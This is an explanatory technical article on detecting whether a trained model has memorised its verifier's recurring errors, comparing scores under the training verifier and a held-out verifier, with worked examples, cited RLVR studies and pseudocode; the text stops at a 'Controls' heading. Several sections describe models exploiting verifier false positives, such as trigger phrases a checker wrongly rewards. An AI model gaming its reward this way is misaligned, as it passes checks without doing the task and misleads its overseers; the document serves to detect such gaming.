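# Testing whether a trained model has memorised its verifier's errors

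## What a verifier's fixed errors are and how a model can memorise them

A verifier is whatever marks a machine-learning model's output right or wrong during training. It can be a person who labels photographs, a test suite that runs a program, a script that compares a final answer with an answer key, another model used as a judge, or a reward model trained on people's preferences to score outputs. Every verifier makes mistakes, and some of them recur whenever it marks the same item. A model trained on those marks for long enough can learn the mistakes along with the task, or instead of it. Researchers can test for this by scoring the trained model with both the training verifier and another verifier that errs equally often but on different items.

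A ten-item example shows why the comparison works. Verifier A has the wrong answer for items 3 and 7, and verifier B has the wrong answer for items 2 and 9, so each is right 80% of the time. A model trains on A's marks. If it learned the truth, it agrees with each verifier on eight items and disagrees on that verifier's two errors. If it copied A, it agrees with A on all ten items but with B on only six, because it differs from B on items 2 and 9, where B is wrong, and on items 3 and 7, where it copied A's errors.

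| What the model did | Correct answers | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the truth | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Copied A on every item | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Copied A's error on item 3 only | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Made errors of its own on items 1 and 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The copy gets a perfect score under verifier A, higher than the model that learned the truth. The copy and the model with its own errors on items 1 and 5 get the same number of answers right, but only the copy scores differently under the two verifiers. The difference between a model's two scores therefore depends on where its errors came from, and a model that is merely weak does not show a difference.

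The *true target* is what the designers want the model to produce, here the ten correct answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that marks every output correctly. Training uses a cheaper, imperfect verifier because the ideal one is often too expensive or technically infeasible. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct output that it rejects. A wrong label on a classification item causes both errors, because the verifier accepts the labelled answer and rejects the correct one.

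In the example, A is the *training verifier* and B is the *held-out verifier*, which has the same kind and rate of error but is not used in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. The *seed gap* is the score under A minus the score under B on the same outputs. It is 0.4 when the model has copied all of A's errors, and proportionally smaller when it has copied fewer. The gap should reveal *noise overfitting*, which means that the model has fitted A's recurring errors instead of the true target or in addition to it.

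### Errors that recur and errors that average out

The example works because A makes the same two mistakes every time. A mistake that recurs at every marking, such as a misprint in an answer key, is a *fixed error*. A judge model that samples its verdicts may reject an answer once and accept the identical answer the next time. A mistake drawn afresh at each marking is a *resampled error*, and it averages out over enough markings.

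Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the arithmetic of the averaging. Let R* be the correct reward, 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The average reward that the model receives is then

E[reward | R*] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R* + ρ₀.

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but a model that maximises its average reward still does best by answering correctly, as long as the two rates sum to less than one. A fixed error removes the advantage of answering correctly, because a verifier that always accepts 41 on an item whose answer is 42 gives 41 full marks every time.

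Human labellers make both fixed and resampled errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes a label as Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ, the true label of item j plus an error that may vary with the annotator i, the item j and the trial t. The part of the error that stays the same across trials is fixed, and the rest is resampled. Some annotators are consistently less reliable than others, and the same annotator may do better or worse depending on circumstances.

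Egashira and colleagues distinguish random noise from systematic errors. Once we know whether an output is correct, random noise doesn't depend on the prompt or the output, whereas systematic errors are a function of both. Random noise can still be fixed. If someone tosses a coin once for each item and stores the resulting wrong labels in a dataset, the noise is random by this definition, but every pass over the data uses the same wrong labels. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any output containing the word "python", training collapsed. When the verifier applied this rule with a probability of 50%, the model no longer exploited it, and learning was close to normal. This fits the averaging argument, because a wrong answer with the keyword now received half a point on average, while a correct answer still received a full point.

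### How the marks enter training

In supervised training the marks are labels. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer for an item, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the labelled answer. Training usually makes many passes, or epochs, through the whole dataset. A wrong label in a stored dataset is therefore a fixed error, whatever its cause. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", every epoch pushes the model towards "dog" on that photograph, while the correctly labelled cats push it the other way. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, cite earlier findings that networks often learn the consistent structure first and the corrupted labels later, and that they can fit even purely random labels.

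To measure what such a network has memorised, Baygorrea and Gomes take the wrongly labelled training items and compute the share on which the model repeats the wrong label (memorised) and the share on which it gives the true answer (retained). The shares need not add up to one, since the model can also give some other wrong answer. A model that guesses evenly among ten digits will match about a tenth of the wrong labels without having memorised any. Baygorrea and Gomes compute a chance level to correct for this, since the *memorised fraction*, strictly speaking, covers only the errors that the model reproduces because it trained on them.

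Duplicates make memorised labels harder to count. If three near-identical items have independently drawn labels, two for one class and one for another, the network has no single label to memorise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) takes memorisation in that case to mean reproducing the mixture, with two thirds for the first class and one third for the second.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers, without a stored mark for each one. An automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that made RLVR popular. GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward,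 divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an output more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose one of four outputs is correct. A perfect verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, so the advantages are about +1.73 for the correct output and −0.58 for each of the others. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the wrong outputs, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then makes that wrong answer more probable instead of less, and reinforces the correct answer less strongly. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four outputs, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

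A fixed error in RLVR can affect a single prompt or outputs that share a property. A wrong entry in the answer key affects one prompt, and the model probably has to see that prompt repeatedly to memorise the error. Egashira and colleagues trained for a single epoch on 32,000 distinct prompts, which leaves little opportunity for this. Other errors follow a rule. Gupta and Joshi mention checkers that may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A model can learn such a rule on some prompts and benefit from it on prompts it has never seen. The seed gap can detect both kinds of learning, but it detects a learned rule only if the held-out verifier does not follow the same one.

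### Which items the verifier gets wrong

Anyone who simulates a faulty verifier has to decide where it errs, and the literature on label noise has three standard models for this. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes them for binary labels.

- *Uniform* noise flips every label with the same probability, below one half.
- *Class-conditional* noise has a separate rate for each true class. A spam labeller might miss 20% of the spam and flag 2% of ordinary mail. The two rates typically have to sum to less than one, though either alone may exceed one half.
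- *Input-dependent* noise varies with the item itself, and is often heavier for borderline cases that a human expert would also find hard. One version, Massart noise, keeps the flip probability of every item under a fixed bound below one half; Tsybakov noise lets it approach one half, provided that few items come that close.

Cai and colleagues' equation describes class-conditional noise in rewards, where the classes are "correct output" and "incorrect output". They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that real verifiers can err more often when an output contains certain phrases.

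With more than two classes, the error rate also depends on how the replacement labels are chosen. Baygorrea and Gomes distinguish between picking from only the incorrect classes and picking from all classes, including the true one. With ten classes and 40% of items selected for relabelling, the first scheme gives 40% wrong labels and the second about 36%. Two verifiers with the same nominal setting can therefore differ by four percentage points in their real error rates, which is a problem for a test that assumes equal rates. Baygorrea and Gomes's pair-flip scheme gives every selected item the label of the next class, so a corrupted 3 always becomes a 4.

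Any of these noise models can produce either fixed or changing errors, depending on whether the noise is drawn once and stored or drawn again at each marking. The choice of noise model does affect what a trained model can learn from the errors. Under uniform noise, nothing in an item shows that its label is wrong, so a model can fit an individual random label only by memorising it, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) argues. Input-dependent noise has a pattern that a model may learn. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) makes this point about human annotators, whose errors correlate with the text they are labelling. A model that learns the features associated with those errors will repeat the annotators' mistakes on new text. A second annotator with the same habits will make many of the same mistakes, and those *shared errors* cancel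 out of the gap.

Some authors sort label noise into "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random" (NCAR, NAR, NNAR), but Diochnos warns that the boundaries between these categories vary between authors. He classes noise that depends on an item's features as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversarial corruption, whereas Frénay and Verleysen, in an earlier taxonomy, class feature-dependent noise as "not at random".

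### Three meanings of "seed"

A seed is a number from which a computer generates a repeatable stream of pseudo-random numbers. Papers on training use the word for at least three different things. The seed gap is named after only one of them, the *verifier seed*, which determines which items or outputs a simulated verifier gets wrong. A simple design feeds the verifier seed and the item's number into a scrambling function that returns a value between 0 and 1, and marks the item wrongly if the value is below 0.2. The same seed and item always return the same value, so the error is fixed. Another seed gives a different set of errors at about the same rate. Real verifiers have no seed, so a second labeller or an independently written test suite has to be used in place of a second seed.

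The *run seed* sets a training run's initial parameters, the order of its data and its sampling. *Verifiable Memory* (2026), for example, repeats all of its training and evaluation with seeds 42, 43 and 44 and reports the mean. Repeating the runs measures how much the result depends on chance in training, but if they share one verifier, they can all memorise the same errors.

An *environment seed* generates the tasks, such as the levels of a game, the starting states of a simulated robot or the questions of a test. The "held-out seeds" in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) are environment seeds that produce new test requests. Egashira and colleagues use "seed" in two senses within one appendix, for generating 500 new arithmetic questions and for repeating their training runs. A good score on held-out environment seeds is evidence that a model can handle new tasks. It does not show whether the model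 has learned the verifier's fixed errors, because the same verifier may well be marking the new tasks and making the same errors.

### A practice with several descriptions

The held-out-verifier comparison has no known founding paper or standard name. The closest recent description comes from Baygorrea and Gomes, who measure how much a classifier's predictions reveal about the noisy labels once the true class is known. In 89 runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this measure increased with the memorised fraction on the training set. It stayed near zero on test images whose noisy labels they drew after training by the same mechanism. Their comparison changes both the images and the errors, while the seed gap keeps the outputs fixed and changes only the verifier.

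*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) uses a related method, which it calls an "independent labeller as a noise meter". The same generator produced the study's training and held-out labels, so both carry the same kind of error. A model from another family relabelled all 1,065 held-out items and differed on 37 of them, and the study scored its trained model against both sets of labels. The trained model had never seen these items, so a difference between its two scores would point more to learned habits of the generator than to memorised items.

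RLVR researchers usually compare a verifier with the ground truth, where it is available, rather than with a second faulty verifier. Egashira and colleagues track the reward from the imperfect verifier alongside an "oracle reward" from the correct one, and Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting protocol includes the same pair. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, lists three ways researchers measure a verifier's own error: its agreement with a fixed reference, the quality of the policy trained with it, and its behaviour on candidates built to score highly without succeeding. The survey does not list comparison with another verifier of the same kind.

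Statistics has an older relative. According to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), Bradley Efron used the word "optimism" in 1986 for the amount by which a model's training error understates its prediction error. The definition in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) keeps the inputs, draws a new set of labels from the same source, and subtracts the error on the old labels from the error on the new ones. The new labels do the job of a held-out verifier. For squared error, the average difference equals

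(2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of items, yᵢ the label of item i and f(xᵢ) the model's prediction for it. Each covariance measures how far a prediction follows the accidents of its own label. An ordinary linear regression with p coefficients and noise variance σ² has an optimism of 2pσ²/n, so five coefficients fitted to 100 points already give 0.1σ². Some fitting of noise is normal, then, even in a very small model.

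Efron derived a more general form of this result in 2004, and *Assessing prediction error of nonparametric regression and classification under Bregman divergence* uses it for error measures other than squared error. In the ten-item example, the full copy of A has an error of 0 on A's labels and 0.4 on B's, so the seed gap is 0.4. Efron's quantity, however, is an average over many possible draws of the labels and is usually used to correct the training error. A seed gap comes from one trained model and two particular sets of mistakes, so it also reflects chance variation in those two draws.

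## Checking whether the errors can be memorised

A seed gap of zero is reassuring only if the model had an opportunity to memorise the verifier's errors. Before building a held-out verifier, a tester should check four conditions in this order:

1. The errors are fixed, so the verifier repeats them when it marks the same output again.
2. The model meets the same items repeatedly during training.
3. The model has the capacity to store the errors item by item.
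4. In reinforcement learning, the model actually produces the outputs that the verifier marks wrongly.

If the verifier does not make the same errors each time, the model has nothing to memorise and the tester can stop. The second and third conditions apply to isolated errors, not to errors that follow a rule.

### Marking the same outputs twice

To measure persistence, the tester takes a sample of the model's outputs, runs the verifier on each of them twice with the settings that training uses, and counts how often the two verdicts differ. Let ε be the verifier's error rate and ρ the correlation between an error at the first marking and an error at the second. (This ρ is unrelated to the error rates ρ₀ and ρ₁ in Cai and colleagues' equation.) If the errors were independent, both verdicts would be wrong on a share ε² of the outputs. Correlation raises that share to ε² + ρε(1 − ε). The verdicts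 differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

2[ε − ε² − ρε(1 − ε)] = 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ).

Suppose the verifier errs on 10% of outputs and its two verdicts on the same output differ 4.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the verdicts would differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The observed rate is a quarter of that, so 1 − ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.75. Both verdicts are then wrong on 7.75% of outputs, so an error at the first marking recurs at the second 77.5% of the time.

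Marking each output twice does not show how the persistence is distributed across outputs. A verifier that is always wrong on 7.7% of outputs, and wrong 2.5% of the time on the rest, has ε = 0.10 and ρ = 0.75. So does a verifier that is wrong 77.5% of the time on 12.9% of outputs and never wrong on the others. In reinforcement learning, the first verifier gives some wrong answers full marks every time, while the second gives some an average mark of 0.775, less than a reliably accepted correct answer would earn. Marking each output ten times would tell the two verifiers apart.

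The calculation needs a value for the error rate ε, so someone has to determine which outputs are actually correct for at least part of the sample. If ε were 5%, the same 4.5% disagreement would give ρ = 0.53. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 outputs, a 95% interval for ρ in the worked case runs from about 0.68 to 0.82.

Correct and incorrect outputs also need separate calculations. Suppose a judge never rejects a correct output, accepts wrong ones 20% of the time, and draws a new verdict independently on every run. If half of the outputs are wrong, it errs on 10% of all outputs, and its verdicts from two runs differ on 16%. Applied to all outputs together, the formula gives ρ = 0.11, although no error persists.

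Deterministic test suites, stored labels and string comparisons have ρ = 1, because they always give the same verdict on the same output. A test suite can have a lower ρ if its test inputs are random or if a program sometimes exceeds its time limit. A judge model with a lower ρ still makes fixed errors if the training system saves its verdicts and reuses them for identical outputs.

Some studies instead report how strongly a checker's failures correlate across different answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a value of 0.53 across eight answers. This measures how far errors cluster on particular prompts, which may partly reflect the prompts' difficulty. It does not measure whether the checker would repeat its verdict on any one answer.

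### Errors redrawn at every encounter

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models under noise that did not persist. They used 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and the model made a group of attempts at each problem. In the main experiment, they flipped all the test results for a group with probability p, and made a new random draw each time a problem was repeated. They scored the trained model with the correct tests on 90 other problems.

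Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 after clean training. It stayed within one percentage point of that at every noise rate tested from 5% to 20%, lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and did substantially worse at 40% and above. The intervals are wide because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If each group is flipped with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 0.6 at p = 0.2 and 0.4 at p = 0.3 as a fraction of the clean value, so the model still moves in the right direction on average. This works because the flips affect different problems on each pass. If they affected the same problems every time, training would consistently push the model towards wrong answers on those problems. Plesner and colleagues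 say their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots of this sort.

Redrawn noise can do more damage when it flips attempts separately instead of in whole groups. At a rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping each attempt separately lowered it to 0.864, though the 0.864 figure rests on only two runs. Separate flips scramble the ranking of attempts within a group, whereas flipping the whole group only reverses it.

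Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score had fallen to 0.652 by the end of training, even as the marks the judge gave rose. A judge's errors depend on the code it is given, so many of them probably recur. But each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in both the rate and the pattern of their errors.

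### Repetition and capacity

The training log records how often the model trained on each item. Near-duplicates with the same wrong label count as repeats. In GRPO, the number of passes through the data is more informative than the number of attempts per pass, because the attempts in one group usually contribute to a single update.

Memorisation may appear only after several passes. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, half of which had a wrong answer in the key. They then checked whether the model's most common answer to each problem was truly correct. Accuracy first rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong keys, but later lagged on those with wrong keys. Yang and colleagues attribute the early progress to shared parameters, because what the model learns from correctly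 keyed problems also helps it solve the others, and for a while this outweighs the pressure from the wrong keys. A seed gap from an early checkpoint could therefore be close to zero even if the model later memorises the errors.

A large language model usually has enough capacity to memorise its verifier's errors, but a linear model with a handful of coefficients does not. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) assembled 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers. Storing an arbitrary whole number between 1 and 1,000 for each problem would take about ten bits, or 16 kilobytes in total, which is negligible for the 7-billion-parameter model they trained.

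A control run is a better check than the parameter count. The tester replaces the training labels with random ones, trains for as long as the real run, and tests whether agreement with the random labels rises above chance on the training items. If it stays at chance, the procedure does not memorise isolated errors in that many steps. This result is harder to interpret for reinforcement learning, because a random label may have had no effect.

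### Whether the model produces the wrong answer

A supervised learner is given the wrong label directly, but in RLVR the answer key stays hidden, so a model can discover that the verifier wrongly accepts 41 only by answering 41. If the model gives that answer with probability q, at least one of K attempts contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. For q = 1%, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including it, and three such groups together have a 38% chance. A tester can estimate q by sampling the model's answers to items with known errors, and should repeat the estimate during training because q changes as the model learns.

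Yang and colleagues call a wrong label *active* if the model can generate it and *inactive* otherwise. When a problem's only answer key is an inactive label, every attempt fails and the problem contributes nothing to training. An attempt that matches an active label earns a positive advantage. Their formal definition puts the boundary at a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives almost any string a tiny probability, so in practice the boundary depends on how many attempts the model makes.

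To compare the two kinds, they trained on 800 problems and varied the share of wrong labels. The inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely to output. The active labels were wrong answers that the model generated during training, because a label prepared in advance might never appear in its output. Even if each of 400 wrong labels had a 50% chance of appearing in any one attempt, the chance of all 400 appearing within eight attempts per problem would be only 21%. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks; before training, the model scored 24.8.

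| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every noise rate, and at 90% they left the model worse than it had been before training. But between 30% and 70%, the difference was less than two points. It was larger on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where the average at 50% noise was 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones. The model can memorise an active label only if the label stays attached to its problem in later passes. If the training system replaces it with a new wrong answer each time, the model has no single error to store.

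Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were almost certain to be active, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated them and then trained on them. They took the dataset from an earlier study, which had reported that models learned well from labels that were all incorrect. When they checked 20 of these labels, they found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with those lists using an automatic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels.

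After three epochs on the labels that remained, the model scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than after training on correct labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

The model also earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels during training than on the correct ones. Much of that difference probably reflects answers the model already preferred, rather than memorisation. To work out the memorised fraction, a tester would have to measure how often the model gave the same wrong answers before training.

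Using random answers as labels did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7–27.8% below the untrained model's after two epochs. Yang and colleagues' inactive labels had no such effect, perhaps because their training sets always included some correct labels.

Human errors in training data also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters for ten epochs on each version. Models trained on the original labels had accuracies 5.7–12.1% lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

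### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random verifier errors change the speed of learning and leave its outcome unchanged. They model how p, the probability of a wrong answer to a prompt, changes during GRPO training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ from Cai and colleagues' equation. p falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative. At J = 0, learning does not push p in either direction. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

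Even on this account, the delay can be long. Without false negatives, the remaining error eventually falls with the inverse square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth requires training for about three times as long. With false negatives, the error falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the same reduction requires training for ten times as long.

The claim about the outcome concerns unlimited training. Rad and colleagues tested their equations by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two epochs. Accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, but it did not reach the same level. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when false negatives predominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. They also point out that many training set-ups penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. With such a penalty, accuracy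 in Rad and colleagues' equations settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) tested whether more computation makes up for a worse verifier. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics problems with controlled false positives and false negatives, and increased the number of attempts per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and the benefit of additional attempts diminished sharply. This is evidence that more attempts do not make up for verifier errors, but it does not quite contradict Rad and colleagues, whose prediction is about more training steps. Extra attempts can average out errors that the verifier draws separately for each attempt, but not an error that recurs whenever the model gives a particular answer.

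Rad and colleagues' argument doesn't cover fixed errors, because J can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the answer key gives 41 but the correct answer is 42. The verifier always rejects the correct answer, so J for this prompt is negative if the model sometimes answers 41 and zero if it never does. The equation predicts that the model will get worse on this prompt in the first case and stay the same in the second. Yang and colleagues distinguish active from inactive labels in the same way. J can still average 0.8 over the dataset, since the average describes the direction of learning on most prompts and hides the ones where the model is learning an error.

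Gupta and Joshi resolve the dispute between "good enough" and "destructive" in much the same way, by distinguishing random flips from a model's own wrong answers. The headline results also come from different noise rates. Zhu and Kang's loss of 8–10 points came from labels that were all wrong. With 10% wrong labels, their average loss was 1.5 points, while Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points at 10% noise, with a wide margin of error. At 50%, redrawn flips may even do more harm than a dataset with wrong labels, because the flips leave no information about correctness on average, whereas the dataset still has correct labels for half the problems. Zhu and Kang tried five modified versions of GRPO on such a dataset, and all five scored only 3.1–7.3% below ordinary GRPO on clean labels.

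So a fixed error does not necessarily reduce benchmark accuracy more than a redrawn one. But the model can learn to reproduce a fixed error, unlike a redrawn one, and none of these benchmark scores directly measures whether it has.

Redrawn noise can also lower scores substantially. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in a set-up without the usual limit on the size of each update. Persistence also doesn't explain why the studies disagree about whether false negatives or false positives are worse. In the ICML study, accuracy fell faster with false negatives. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), 10% false negatives lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 48.4 to 47.8, while 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. To isolate the effect of persistence, an experimenter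 would have to train the same model on the same items at the same error rate, once with stored errors and once with redrawn ones.

### Errors that follow the form of the answer

Simulated noise usually affects items at random, but Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that the errors of four mathematics answer checkers depend heavily on how an answer looks. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers. Most kept the mathematical meaning, for example by adding a space or changing the notation for a fraction, so any rejection was a mistake. Others changed the meaning, so any acceptance was a mistake. This produced 307,420 verdicts without anyone having to judge an answer by hand.

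The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify, a widely used library, in its default configuration. It accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Another checker compared numbers with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its 16.0% error rate on these answers is an average over both groups.

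Xin did not train any models, and real models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for training. They do show why a tester should break errors down by visible properties such as format, length and the size of the number. These checkers would give almost exactly the same marks if they marked the same answers twice, and a model only has to produce the relevant form to learn their preferences. False positives that the model can trigger at will are harmful, unlike a learned habit of leaving out full stops.

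The choice of a second checker also matters. In the audit, two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers, but a string-based checker and the one with the numerical tolerance disagreed on only 0.4% of those on which both returned a verdict. A model that had adapted to the formats accepted by one of this second pair would get nearly the same score from the other, so the seed gap would not reveal the adaptation.

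## Setting up the test

The procedure has seven steps. It is easiest to follow with a simulated verifier, because the tester knows the correct answers and chooses where the verifier makes errors.

1. Fix the false-positive and false-negative rates. Before training, also write down how long it will last, which checkpoint will count and how many held-out verifiers will mark it.
2. Give the training verifier A one verifier seed and each held-out verifier another. Derive every error from a hash (a repeatable scrambling function).
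3. Confirm that the verifiers have nearly equal error rates in practice and that their errors are uncorrelated.
4. Train the model on A's marks alone.
5. Run the trained model on its training items and save the outputs.
6. Mark the saved outputs with A, with every held-out verifier and, where possible, with the correct answers.
7. Subtract the average held-out score from the score under A.

```
function u(seed, key):
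    return SHA256(seed, key), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

function mark(seed, item, output):
    answer  = normalise(output)
    correct = (answer == truth[item])
    rate    = false_negative_rate if correct else false_positive_rate
    if u(seed, (item, answer)) < rate:
        return not correct            # a fixed error
    return correct

train the model on train_items, with mark(A, item, output) as the reward
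outputs  = the trained model's outputs on train_items, saved once
score(s) = average of mark(s, item, outputs[item]) over train_items
gap      = score(A) - average of score(s) over the held-out seeds
```

The hash must give the same result on every machine and in every run. SHA-256 does, but Python's built-in hash for text changes between runs by default, so using it would make A's errors in training differ from its errors in scoring.

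The normalising function reduces a response to the part that matters, such as its final answer. Two responses that reason differently but both end in 41 then get the same verdict. Without this step, almost every response would hash to a new value, and the errors would in effect be resampled. For programs, the tester could use the values each program returns on a fixed list of inputs.

For classification labels, the hash key is the item alone, and a second hash picks the wrong label. A wrong answer key in RLVR works the same way, except that the wrong answer should be one the model produces. The code above instead gives each answer to an item its own chance of a wrong verdict, which can reward more errors than the nominal rate suggests. If the false-positive rate is 10% and the model tries ten different wrong answers to an item, A has a 65% chance of accepting at least one.

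### Matching the verifiers

Two seeds with the same nominal error rate rarely give the same number of errors. With 500 items and a 20% rate, the realised error rates of two verifiers typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points. Even a model that learned the truth would show a gap of that size. When the key is the item alone, the tester can avoid this by sorting the items by hash value and assigning errors to the lowest 20%.

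To check for correlation, the tester counts the items that both verifiers get wrong. If each verifier errs independently on 20% of 10,000 items, the expected count is 400, and the actual count should usually fall between about 370 and 430. A much larger count would suggest a mistake in the code, such as failing to pass the seed to the hash.

When errors also depend on the answer, the tester should compare the rates on the untrained model's outputs. After training, A may have a higher error rate than the held-out verifiers on the model's outputs because the model has learned which wrong answers A accepts. The test is meant to detect this effect, so the tester shouldn't adjust the verifiers to remove it. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's outputs at the start and end of training.

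### Seen items and new items

The items can be ones the model trained on or new ones, and either the training verifier A or a held-out verifier B can mark them, which gives four cells. Suppose the labels are binary, each verifier independently mislabels 20% of items, and the model has memorised every label A gave it. It is right on 85% of new items.

| | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Difference |
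|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| New items | 71% | 71% | 0 points |

On seen items, the model agrees with B only where A and B give the same label, which happens when both are right (64% of items) or both are wrong (4%). On new items, the model has no label from A to repeat.

The zero in the second row does not depend on these numbers. A model's answer to a new item depends on the item's content and on what the model learned in training. Whether A errs on that item depends on a hash value that had no part in training. A's error is therefore independent of the model's answer once we know whether the answer is correct, and so is B's. If the model answers a share *a* of new items correctly, its expected score under either verifier is

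a(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − a)ρ₀,

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the false-positive and false-negative rates as before. The two scores can differ only by chance, even for a complete memoriser. A test for memorised item-by-item errors must therefore use the training items.

New items are still worth marking. If the errors are random and the model shows a clear gap on new items, something is wrong with the set-up. The verifiers may have unequal error rates, or the new set may include some training items.

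### Errors that follow a feature

New items become informative when A's errors follow a feature that the model can learn. Suppose A accepts any response containing "Certainly", while B has a different trigger phrase. A model that opens every response with "Certainly" gets full marks from A, even on questions it has never seen. One model that Egashira and colleagues trained with this trigger, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, answered 64.3% of new arithmetic questions correctly, compared with 85.6% after clean training. If such a model always used the trigger and rarely used B's phrase, the gap between its scores from A and B on new questions would be about 36 points.

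The four cells help separate the two kinds of learning. A gap that appears only on seen items suggests that the model memorised those items, while a gap of the same size on both seen and new items suggests that it learned a feature. But the new items must include cases where the feature matters. Xin found a checker that accepted off-by-one answers when the numbers were large, and a set of problems with small answers would not expose that error.

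To simulate errors of this kind, the verifier seed can determine the trigger. The triggers then need to be about equally easy to exploit, and they can be matched using Egashira and colleagues' selection procedure. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and kept the 149 three-token phrases that contained only letters and had a frequency between 5% and 15%. For each phrase, they computed a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to responses containing it. A positive value means these responses are better than the average response to the same question.

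Results from one run per trigger suggest that a tester should match triggers on frequency as well as conditional advantage, especially if each trigger will serve as a training verifier in turn. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13, but their frequencies were 5.9% and 12.8%. The model's true reward reached 0.89 with "let me verify" as the trigger, but fell to 0.02 with "reason step by", where the model learned to repeat the prompt.

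### Controls

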